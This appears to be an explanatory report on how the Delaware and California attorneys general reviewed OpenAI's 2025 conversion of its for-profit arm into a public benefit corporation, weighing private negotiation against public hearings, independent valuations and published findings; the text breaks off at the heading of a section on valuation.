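# Private negotiation or public process: how attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

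## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorney general's role as guardian of charitable assets

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization under Delaware law. In 2019 its board added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Investors and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now hold ordinary shares in the PBC. OpenAI calls the transaction a recapitalization.

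The attorneys general of Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, and California, where it operates, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both investigated for more than a year, negotiated with OpenAI in private, and agreed not to object, on conditions. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, which she announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI. He credited "extensive negotiations" for the concessions he had won, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

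An ordinary technology company can reorganize its share structure without asking either of them. OpenAI could not, because of what it was in 2015.

### What a charity may do with its property

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may run a business, charge for its work and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not issue stock, pay dividends or hand its profits to the people who run it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint, according to *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a handbook chapter for attorneys general. The organization must put whatever it earns back into its purpose. In return for the public benefit they provide, charities receive advantages, chiefly the chance of tax exemption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*.

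OpenAI's founders accepted these terms in their certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, which OpenAI later filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate declares the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director or any other private person. If the corporation closes, what remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. The founders described the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. By 2025 OpenAI's articles had a more ambitious version, which the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), signed by lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, among others, quotes as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."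 OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A charitable asset is property that a charity may use only for its stated purpose. The term covers cash and buildings, but also a charity's shares in a subsidiary, its patents and its contractual claims to future profits. A charity can sell these assets, but their value must stay in charitable use. The nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) noted in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that federal tax law would let OpenAI's nonprofit sell its assets and pass the proceeds to another charity, provided that the buyer paid fair market value. If the buyer paid only half of that, the other half would move from the charity into private hands, even if the contract was properly signed.

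Even when a charity gets a fair price for its assets, it must still keep to its purpose. The leading California example is the state supreme court's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college had trained osteopaths since 1914. In 1961 most of its 26 trustees began turning it into a conventional medical school, and three sued to stop them. The attorney general had already reviewed the plan and decided against legal action because the changes would not harm the public interest. The court called that test "clearly incorrect." People had given money for osteopathy, and a conventional medical school served a different purpose, however useful it was to Californians. The court decided only that the three trustees could sue, and left for trial whether the college had actually abandoned its purpose. Delaware's courts also treat a charity's general assets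 as devoted to that charity's own purposes, according to Aprill and colleagues.

A reviewer of OpenAI's plan therefore had to establish that the nonprofit got full value for whatever it gave up and that the new arrangement served the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Jobs in San Francisco would not be evidence of either point.

### Why the attorney general acts for everyone else

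The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who misuses its funds, but a charity's beneficiaries usually can't, because they are an indefinite class of people, none of whom has a definite claim on the property. The Supreme Court of California observed in *Holt* that there is usually nobody willing to bear the burden of a lawsuit or able to represent the public properly. English common law gave the attorney general the job of suing on the public's behalf, and American states inherited the arrangement. Carlson and Calder write that in most states, only the attorney general has standing (the legal right to bring a case) when someone misappropriates charitable funds or a director breaches a duty to the charity. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets.

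This idea applies about as broadly as it can to OpenAI. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identified as "all of humanity." A schoolteacher in Nairobi is therefore a beneficiary whom an elected official in Delaware represents, and she very likely has no right to go to court herself to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.

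The exceptions are narrow for OpenAI. *Holt* allows dissenting trustees to sue in California. In Delaware, Aprill and colleagues explain, a charity's members can sue on its behalf, but its directors cannot sue as directors. The bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 made the directors the only members and ended their membership on the day they left the board. Under those bylaws, only sitting directors could challenge a board decision this way. A Delaware court could authorize an outsider to sue, but that would be rare. It is less clear whether donors can sue, and whether Musk's gifts gave him that right was one of the issues in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

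The attorneys general of Delaware and California have different roles. Delaware handles questions about the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as who sits on its board. California's claim rests on the charitable assets and business within its borders, and its supervision extends to charities incorporated elsewhere. The recitals to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI identify the nonprofit as one of these out-of-state charities.

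The two attorneys general can demand information from a charity, object, negotiate and sue, but they cannot run it. They have wide freedom in choosing among these powers. Carlson and Calder describe a range from an informal meeting to a full investigation leading to negotiation, mediation or trial. Many states also require a charity to notify the attorney general before it sells significant assets, so that the attorney general can review the deal while it can still be changed.

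As the judges in *Holt* recognized, this arrangement has a weakness because an attorney general may not know what is going on inside a charity, or may not understand it well enough to see the harm, and has plenty of other work. The attorney general in that case had applied the wrong test, and the mistake came to light because three insiders were able to sue. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) saw a flaw in a system that left a decision of this size to two state officials, as it did in 2025, and proposed that Congress charter the leading AI companies instead.

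### OpenAI's three structures

From 2015 to 2019, OpenAI consisted only of the nonprofit. It was funded by donations, which totaled $130.5 million according to Not for Private Gain. Its leaders then concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars in computing power, which donors would not supply.

OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit controlled a new partnership, OpenAI LP, through a wholly owned company that ran it as general partner. Investors and employees could own stakes in the partnership, but a cap limited the total each could receive. Under a hypothetical tenfold cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $100 million. Later investors were to have lower caps, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in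 the spirit of a donation." Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The nonprofit's claim on the profits above the caps would be worth little if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if it achieved its stated goal of building artificial general intelligence. The nonprofit may also have owned part of the profits below the caps, but outsiders could not tell how much. Aprill and colleagues could determine from a tax filing only that its interest was 50 percent or less.

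OpenAI's first plan for replacing this structure, in 2024, would have removed the nonprofit from control of the business. The company dropped that idea in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. The restructuring that closed in October removed the caps and gave all holders the same kind of stock, which rises and falls in value with the company. The nonprofit received 26 percent, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing valuation. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

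The nonprofit controls the PBC's board through Class N shares, which are separate from its 26 percent stake and carry the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the nonprofit could therefore sell its whole stake and still control the board. It could also give up that control, since the MOU lets the nonprofit's own directors decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. At closing, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. By October 2026, nine of eleven did, according to the critics' website OpenAI Report Card.

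The two boards owe different duties, and different people can enforce them. The nonprofit's directors must serve the mission, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't. The PBC's directors must balance the mission against other interests, except on safety and security, where a term the attorneys general obtained requires them to consider only the mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, argued on a Lawfare podcast that only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for getting the balance wrong. That leaves the nonprofit's control of the PBC as the main way a public official can influence the business.

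The nonprofit kept control and, in effect, traded its claim on everything above the caps for about a quarter of the company and a warrant. Whether this was a good trade depends on what the old claim was worth.

### The procedures in dispute

Lawyers call a transaction that moves a charity's business or assets into a for-profit company a *conversion*. The most familiar kind is a health conversion, in which a nonprofit hospital or health insurer becomes a commercial one or sells itself to one. Jennings's office used the word "convert" for OpenAI's first plan and "recapitalization" for the final one. The choice of word matters because there are two views of whether anything converted in 2025. On one view nothing did, because OpenAI's business had been in a for-profit company since 2019 and the nonprofit kept control of it. On the other view the nonprofit's claim on the profits above the caps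 was a charitable asset, and it passed to the other shareholders.

A hypothetical sale shows why the procedures matter. A charity runs a laboratory that tests soil cheaply for small farmers. Its board agrees to sell the laboratory for $4 million to a company in which the charity's manager has a stake, and to spend the money on grants. The attorney general asks questions, talks to the board and decides not to object. A farmer who reads the newspaper report learns only that the laboratory has a new owner and that the attorney general is satisfied.

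A *public hearing* is a session announced in advance at which anyone may comment before the regulator decides. California's statute on hospital sales calls it a public meeting. If the regulator holds one, the farmer learns the terms while they can still change. She also tells the regulator two things that neither the board nor the buyer had any reason to mention, that the laboratory holds thirty years of soil records and that a seed company tried to buy them last spring.

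An *independent appraisal* is an estimate of the charitable assets' value by an expert who works for neither side. The appraiser values the equipment, customers and soil records at $5.5 million. Anyone who reads the appraisal can see that the price is $1.5 million too low.

A *fairness opinion* is a narrower statement by a financial adviser that the price falls within a fair range. Here the range might run from $3.8 million to $6 million, so the $4 million price would pass. The adviser and the appraiser can both be right, but a farmer who sees only the fairness opinion would not learn of the $5.5 million figure. In the MOU, the California Attorney General relied on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, which is the language of fairness opinions.

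*Findings* are the regulator's written statement of the facts it established and the reasons for its decision. The attorney general might write that the laboratory is worth $5.5 million, that the manager stayed out of the vote, and that the sale may proceed if the buyer makes up the difference and holds testing fees down for ten years. The farmer could not tell from a list of conditions alone why they were enough or what facts they were based on.

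An attorney general can follow some of these procedures without the others. She can commission an excellent appraisal and never publish it, or hold a crowded hearing and never explain the result. She could also quite possibly get the full $5.5 million in private negotiations, faster and with less fuss. The farmers would then be no poorer than under the most open process, but they would have to trust her that this was true.

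Critics and defenders of the OpenAI review both accept that the attorneys general had to examine the deal, but they disagree about how much of the process the public should have seen or joined. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) cited its board's engagement with both offices, and in *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the changes resulting from those talks had left OpenAI better. Critics had urged the same officials to step in, and the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked Bonta to halt the restructuring and account for the full value of the charitable assets. Critics want hearings, an independent appraisal and a written decision, as California requires when a nonprofit hospital changes hands, whether or not the hospital statutes cover an AI company. Defenders argue that the law had already given the public a representative, and that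 Jennings and Bonta could bargain harder for the public in private.

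## How the two reviews were run and what was published

The public knew about both reviews while they were under way. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI was in talks with California's attorney general, Delaware's attorney general confirmed a separate inquiry to a court the following month, and both offices publicly rebuked OpenAI's board over safety in September 2025. But the offices negotiated with OpenAI in private, and outsiders first saw the final terms on the day OpenAI closed the deal.

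### From the first questions to the revised plan

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit company. California's starting date is less clear. In an October 2025 statement, Bonta said his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half." Taken literally, that puts the start around April 2024, about five months before Reuters reported the plan, but he may have been rounding up.

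California sent OpenAI written questions on 6 December 2024, and The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* described them the following month. Deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin cited the dedication clause in the company's articles and asked about the restructuring plan, how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. California therefore asked about their value almost eleven months before it signed the MOU.

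Lamerdin asked OpenAI to respond by 8 January 2025. When The Markup asked whether it had, a spokesperson replied, "To protect its integrity, we're unable to comment on an ongoing investigation." OpenAI also declined to discuss the letter on the record. If the company gave a value for the assets in its reply, the MOU does not include it.

OpenAI announced its first plan on 27 December 2024. Delaware put its review on the public record within days by filing an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in a California federal court. In the brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case, Attorney General Jennings told the judge that she was reviewing the proposed changes. Business Standard dates the brief to 29 December, and Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported it on 2 January. A much later Philadelphia Inquirer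 article, *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, says both attorneys general filed court papers challenging the plan. The reports from the time support only that Delaware filed one brief announcing a review.

The brief may also have affected the lawsuit. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, wrote that Delaware's statement "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness" to block the deal. If he was right, the private review made it less likely that a court would examine the deal publicly.

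On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced an outline of its revised plan, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that "details remain to be determined" and promised the nonprofit a "substantial" stake without saying how large.

The two offices spent the summer on the new plan and said little about it. On 5 September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI's board a letter about safety. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) summarized it the same day. The letter called the deaths "unacceptable" and told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, and that the two attorneys general would enforce that obligation. So they were willing to press OpenAI in public on safety while still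 negotiating with it, but they did not do so on the nonprofit's stake or the profit caps.

### How long the final terms were on the table

Formal notice of the recapitalization came in two parts, on 10 and 13 October 2025. California and OpenAI signed the MOU on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice and 14 days after the second. OpenAI closed the deal on 28 October.

The dates suggest that the regulators had about two weeks with the final terms, but they don't establish it. The MOU identifies the notices only by date, so a reader can't tell whether they contained the final terms, an earlier version or only a summary. There is reason to think the regulators had less time with some terms and more with others.

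The talks continued after the notices were submitted. On 28 October Altman posted that he had spoken to Bonta two weeks earlier, which would be about a day after the second notice. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes the post, in which Altman says he assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California "if sued." A lawsuit was evidently still possible in mid-October. Any condition the two sides settled after that conversation was agreed less than two weeks before California signed.

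However, both offices had been studying the May outline for 25 weeks by then, and Delaware had lawyers and a financial adviser helping it. Both offices very likely saw drafts of the important documents well before the formal notices. They didn't have to understand OpenAI's finances from scratch in 17 days, which would have been far too little time.

In the MOU, Bonta's office asked for more time to review later changes to OpenAI's structure than it had between formal notice and signature for the structure itself. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights. The 21 days start only once the notice includes all the material facts. Had the same rule applied to the recapitalization, OpenAI could not have closed before 31 October, even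 if the first notice was complete.

Outsiders had no time to review the terms before OpenAI completed the restructuring. Bonta's statement went online at 7:26 a.m. California time on 28 October. The same day, Jennings announced her decision and OpenAI announced that the recapitalization was complete. The PBC's certificate of incorporation, which contains several of the terms the attorneys general had obtained, also dates from 28 October. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who had followed the restructuring for a year, got a copy and posted it.

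Until then, the public could comment on the May outline and on what the press had found out. The reported value of the nonprofit's stake kept changing. In January 2025 it was about $30 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two offices to reject a stake of $100 billion. The final figure was $130 billion, plus the warrant.

### Who negotiated

Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, represented the state in the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to support him. Her spokesman, Mat Marshall, told the newspaper that the state doesn't often intervene at this level, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital.

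Less is publicly known about California's team. Lamerdin wrote the December letter, and Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed the MOU. The MOU also refers to Bonta's "advisors" but doesn't name them or describe their work.

Lawyers from two prominent firms, Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, signed OpenAI's May letter to Bonta. Altman's post makes clear that he also dealt with Bonta personally. Microsoft had its own power to block the restructuring and negotiated separately with OpenAI. It consented in return for new partnership terms and its stake in the PBC, and announced this on the same day that the attorneys general announced their decisions.

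Renny Hwang signed the MOU on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the companies the nonprofit controls. This is common in corporate groups and doesn't prove who argued for what. But the deal divided value between the nonprofit and the other shareholders, and the published agreement doesn't identify anyone who bargained for the nonprofit alone. Jennings saw looking after the nonprofit's interests as part of her own job. Her office says she spent the months after May reviewing the plan and "working to ensure the nonprofit's interests were well represented."

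### How outsiders could take part

Anyone could write to the attorneys general, and many people did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, began writing to both offices after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. Meta, a competitor, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 asking him to stop the conversion. In April 2025, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, filed its petition. The open letter from former employees and others followed about two weeks later, as Fortune reported, and its organizers sent a second letter on 12 May in response to the revised plan.

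Public Citizen addressed its letter to the California office's Public Inquiry Unit, and so did OpenAI's lawyers when they answered the petition. But OpenAI also had direct talks with the office. Its lawyers mentioned matters "we've discussed in detail with your office," and the petitioners had no way of knowing what those discussions had covered.

Musk sought more than a hearing by letter and applied to California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general's office refused. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) notified the federal court of the refusal on 15 April, and OpenAI's lawyers later quoted its line leaving questions about the nonprofit's tax exemption to the Internal Revenue Service. In this one case, California gave an outsider a written answer with at least one reason, and the answer became public because OpenAI found it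 useful in court.

OpenAI also ran its own consultation. It had set up a commission to advise the nonprofit on its charitable work, and the commission asked many organizations for ideas, including all the petitioners. The organizations could suggest how the nonprofit might spend its money on health, education or public services, but the commission did not ask how much money the nonprofit should have.

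OpenAI did reply to the coalition's petition in detail. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is a 13-page letter to Bonta dated 15 May, which neither OpenAI nor Bonta's office announced. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded a copy to the journalist behind Obsolete, annoyed that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk." Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* was the first to report on the letter.

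The letter is the best available evidence of what OpenAI was telling the regulators. In it, OpenAI denied that the restructuring was a conversion and argued that the petitioners' demand for a valuation rested on a change of control that would not happen. It told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of its existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changing it. It also said that the nonprofit had received fair market value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it moved into the capped-profit company in 2019, but it gave no figure from that valuation.

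The petition had raised the questions of how far Bonta's authority over OpenAI extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI's lawyers declined to discuss either question, which they considered "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation" with the two offices. This was a sensible way to negotiate, since neither side gains by disputing jurisdiction while talks are going well. It also meant that nobody had to answer the petitioners on points that a court, or a regulator writing a reasoned decision, would have had to settle.

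Publishing the letter also let critics check it. A former employee who had signed the 2023 staff letter supporting Altman disputed OpenAI's account of why employees had supported him, telling Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line" in a share sale at the time. Obsolete also noted that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, which seems to conflict with the claim about reluctant investors. Both could be true, since a round can turn some investors away while others decline to join. Still, a regulator might want to ask the company about the apparent conflict, which came up only because someone leaked the letter.

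Outside comment probably had some influence. The organizers of the open letter had suggested ways to make the mission legally binding on the PBC, and a version of one suggestion, limited to safety and security, ended up in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. But Jennings's announcement doesn't mention any comments from the public, so an outsider can't tell which arguments her office considered or why it rejected some of them.

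### Which documents the public has

The published record is uneven. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), by the organizers of the open letter, reviews that record and cites individual paragraphs of both states' documents in its footnotes. It cites neither the October notices nor any valuation. The table lists what has been published and how.

| Kind of document | Status | What the public has | Source |
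|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of 10 and 13 October 2025 | Not published | The two dates | California Attorney General |
| California's questions of December 2024 | Published in part | A press report with quotations | The Markup |
| OpenAI's submissions | Published in part | The letter of 15 May 2025, through a journalist | Obsolete |
| Valuation work | Not published | The name of Delaware's adviser | Delaware Department of Justice |
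| Findings | Not published | Jennings's aims, but no account of what she established | Delaware Department of Justice |
| Conditions | Published | About 20 commitments to each state | Not For Private Gain |
| Final agreement | Published | California's MOU and Delaware's Statement of No Objection | Not For Private Gain |
| Documents of the deal itself | Published in part | The PBC's certificate of incorporation, but not the full terms of the warrant | Not For Private Gain |

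Critics are right that the attorneys general held no hearings and published no findings. Jennings's announcement describes outside counsel, a financial adviser and coordination with California. Bonta's describes an investigation and negotiations. A public hearing would have left traces, but neither office's account nor the detailed record that Not For Private Gain assembled contains any, so it is safe to conclude that neither state held one.

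The public did get the MOU, though, which is a complete and fairly readable agreement. Bonta and OpenAI also agreed in it that they had no other understandings on the subject, "oral or otherwise," so they had no secret side deal unless both signed something false. Anyone can read the conditions and check whether OpenAI is keeping them.

Some of the conditions depend on documents that are not public. For example, the nonprofit's safety committee has a right to approve the PBC's decisions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization." Readers would need the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution on the committee's powers to know what that practice was, but the MOU quotes only one sentence from it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the rest, along with the terms of the warrant. On the day of the announcements, Stanford law professor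 Robert Bartlett told CalMatters that he still couldn't tell how far the two boards would overlap or who would sit on the safety committee, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. In July 2026, according to its members' account in Fortune (2026), the coalition wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, urging it to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before selling shares to the public.

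The MOU contains almost no reasons for Bonta's decision. It opens with nine recitals, the clauses that explain the background to an agreement. Six describe what OpenAI does for California, such as hiring people, paying taxes and remaining based there. The only sum of money in the document is the "over a billion dollars" that OpenAI is supposed to contribute to the state's economy each year. The MOU doesn't state the size or value of the nonprofit's stake, mention the warrant, or put a value on the rights that the nonprofit gave up.

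On value and mission, the two questions that mattered most, Bonta stated what he was relying on rather than what he had found. He would not object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was financially fair. The last paragraph adds that he was "expressly and solely relying upon" information and representations that OpenAI had supplied and asserted to be true. There is a good legal reason for this wording: if OpenAI misled his office, his promise not to object no longer holds. His staff may well have reached firm conclusions in a year and a half of work, but readers could not learn from the MOU what they were.

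Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, explained slightly more. She named three aims for her review: to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to see that the nonprofit was treated fairly, financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. These are the right subjects for findings, but her announcement goes straight from the aims to the list of commitments. It names Moelis but doesn't report what Moelis concluded, and it gives no figure for the nonprofit's stake, so the publicly cited $130 billion is OpenAI's own number.

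The Statement of No Objection largely parallels California's MOU. Not For Private Gain matches 17 of the Statement's numbered paragraphs to paragraphs in the MOU, and all 17 are commitments by OpenAI. The promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, which comes first in the MOU, has no counterpart among them. After reading both documents closely, the group still could not tell whether the nonprofit had come out ahead, because OpenAI had not fully disclosed either the economics of the warrant or the details of the old profit caps.

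A little of the reasoning has come out in interviews. Both states required the PBC to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles from the company's early years that includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The two agreements don't show whether the regulators regarded this as a major concession or a formality. Two days after the deal closed, the Financial Times quoted a lawyer in Jennings's office who said the charter had been "important to us" and was one of the key concessions they had won.

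## The case for hearings and published findings

Neither attorney general held a public hearing on OpenAI's restructuring, and apparently nobody asked for one before the deal closed. In their main letters and petitions, from January 2024 to September 2025, the leading critics asked for investigations, lawsuits, valuations and a meeting, but not for a hearing or written findings. The case for both therefore rests on arguments that critics made mostly in support of stronger remedies.

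### What the critics asked for

Public Citizen (2024) wrote first. In January 2024, eight months before news of the restructuring plan came out, it urged Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit side had taken control of the nonprofit, and to consider dissolving the nonprofit if so. If OpenAI dissolved or converted, the group wanted him to repeat what California had done with the health insurer Blue Cross of California, starting with a full assessment of the nonprofit's assets. That September, Public Citizen (2024) proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent board of experts to track how close the company was to AGI. The board would report to Bonta in detail and to the public in brief. Because it would have started work after a conversion, it could not have reviewed the conversion itself.

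On 29 January 2025, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition described California's procedure for hospitals to Bonta in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). The coalition wrote that, after a wave of health conversions, the legislature passed a law in 1996 requiring public input, an independent assessment of the assets' fair market value and the attorney general's written consent. For OpenAI, the coalition asked for the independent valuation but not the public input. It also asked for an investigation, a court order to stop the restructuring until the assets were safe, and a meeting with Bonta, which would have let only the coalition be heard.

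The coalition's petition of 9 April, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), has a longer list of demands, which does not include a public hearing. The petitioners wanted an investigation with forensic accounting to trace the nonprofit's money and property. They also wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI and obtain an account of every asset the nonprofit had received, spent, invested or developed. They wanted the valuation of these assets to include the nonprofit's right to control the company, and the assets to go to independent charities.

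The petitioners wanted a court to examine the restructuring, which in one way would have been more open than a hearing. In a lawsuit, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a case that goes to judgment usually ends with a judge's published reasons.

The April letter *Not for Private Gain* also relied on the attorneys general to get the facts. It listed 13 questions for them to investigate, including which directors had taken part in decisions about the restructuring, what conflicts of interest they had, and whether any of them would receive shares. It complained that OpenAI had not answered such questions publicly, but it did not ask the attorneys general to publish the answers. It suggested that they might appoint an independent body to oversee the governance changes it wanted at OpenAI.

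By summer, the critics were asking for more disclosure. Aguilar and Bracy, two of the coalition's leaders, wrote in CalMatters' *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* that the public deserved "answers and transparency." On 4 August the coalition, the Not For Private Gain organizers and a watchdog group called The Midas Project published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They addressed it to OpenAI rather than to the regulators. According to a press release from Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group whose general counsel helped write the April letter, it put seven questions to the company:

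- Would OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
- Would the nonprofit lose its power?
- Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest?
- What would happen to the caps on investors' profits?
- Would OpenAI commercialize AGI?
- Would it keep to its charter?
- What did the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary say?

The documents of 28 October answered several of these, too late for anyone outside to influence the terms.

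Some critics came close to asking for a hearing. In the August press release, Aguilar said the public deserved "a seat at the table." *Public needs more details on OpenAI restructure proposal*, which he and Hedley wrote for Capitol Weekly, said the public "should decide for itself" whether to give up its existing protections for a richer and more competitive OpenAI. But they didn't propose a procedure for making that decision. One likely reason is that most critics wanted to stop the restructuring, while regulators usually hold hearings on deals they might approve.

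Nobody had requested a hearing, so it would be unfair to accuse Bonta and Jennings of refusing one. But they could have held one anyway, and the critics' arguments about what the public was owed apply whether or not anyone asked.

### The public as beneficiary

The signatories of the August letter called themselves the "legal beneficiaries" of OpenAI's mission and complained that OpenAI was making a deal on humanity's behalf "without allowing us to see the contract ..." (Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*).

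People normally expect notice and a chance to object before someone negotiates away part of what is held for their benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries almost certainly can't sue, so a chance to comment is the only protection they could use themselves.

An obvious objection to hearings is that the attorney general already represents the public. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), Jennings described her long negotiation with OpenAI as work for the public's benefit. An attorney general who represents everyone can hardly consult each person before she settles.

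But a good lawyer asks the client what happened before settling the case. OpenAI's beneficiaries include former employees who know how its board worked, and when the company's letter to Bonta leaked, one of them immediately disputed part of it. Jennings and Bonta could have interviewed such people privately, and may have done so. The practical reason for a public invitation is that they could not have known in advance everyone who had something useful to say.

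The demand to "sign off" goes too far, since billions of people can't approve a contract and the law leaves the decision to the attorneys general. A hearing in Los Angeles or Wilmington would also have been a poor way to consult all of humanity, because most of those able to attend would have lived nearby. The public's status as beneficiary is therefore a better argument for publishing the terms and accepting written comments, which the schoolteacher in Nairobi could also send, than for holding a hearing.

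### Who bargained for the nonprofit

The critics' second argument concerns conflicts of interest. Public Citizen made it most fully on 17 December 2024, in *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. At the time, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business and compensate the nonprofit.

A fair price usually requires a seller willing to refuse a bad offer. Public Citizen didn't believe the nonprofit's board would refuse one. In its view, the directors who joined after the board fired and rehired Altman in 2023 were there to help the business. Altman was both a director of the nonprofit and chief executive of the company that would pay it. The board had also discussed giving him shares. Bloomberg reported that these might amount to 7 percent of the company, or roughly $10 billion, although Altman apparently denied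 this to employees. OpenAI had reportedly promised its latest investors that the business would escape the nonprofit's control within two years. If so, the nonprofit had agreed to sell before it knew the price. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, said in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025) that OpenAI would be compensating the nonprofit sector "basically by paying themselves."

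Public Citizen also rejected the usual remedies for a conflict of interest. It argued that keeping Altman out of the negotiations would not be enough because the remaining directors were close to him, and that any outside expert paid by OpenAI to set the price would have the same conflict. It concluded that the money should go to a new charity. The coalition also wanted a new nonprofit, with a board chosen through a transparent process, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI’s Nonprofit Governance*.

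In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, which removed part of the problem. But the nonprofit would still exchange its claim on profits above the caps for shares, and the same directors would decide what to accept. After the restructuring closed, Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two sets of duties apart while sitting on both boards.

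The attorneys general were also involved in the negotiations, though the August signatories described OpenAI as negotiating with itself behind closed doors. The attorneys general's lawyers had no stake in OpenAI, and Jennings had hired her own investment bank, Moelis, which largely answers Public Citizen's objection to experts paid by OpenAI. But if the nonprofit's directors couldn't bargain hard with the company, the nonprofit depended almost entirely on these officials and their advisers. A more serious conflict of interest on the board therefore makes it more important for the public to know how well the regulators did their work.

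### A valuation that outsiders can check

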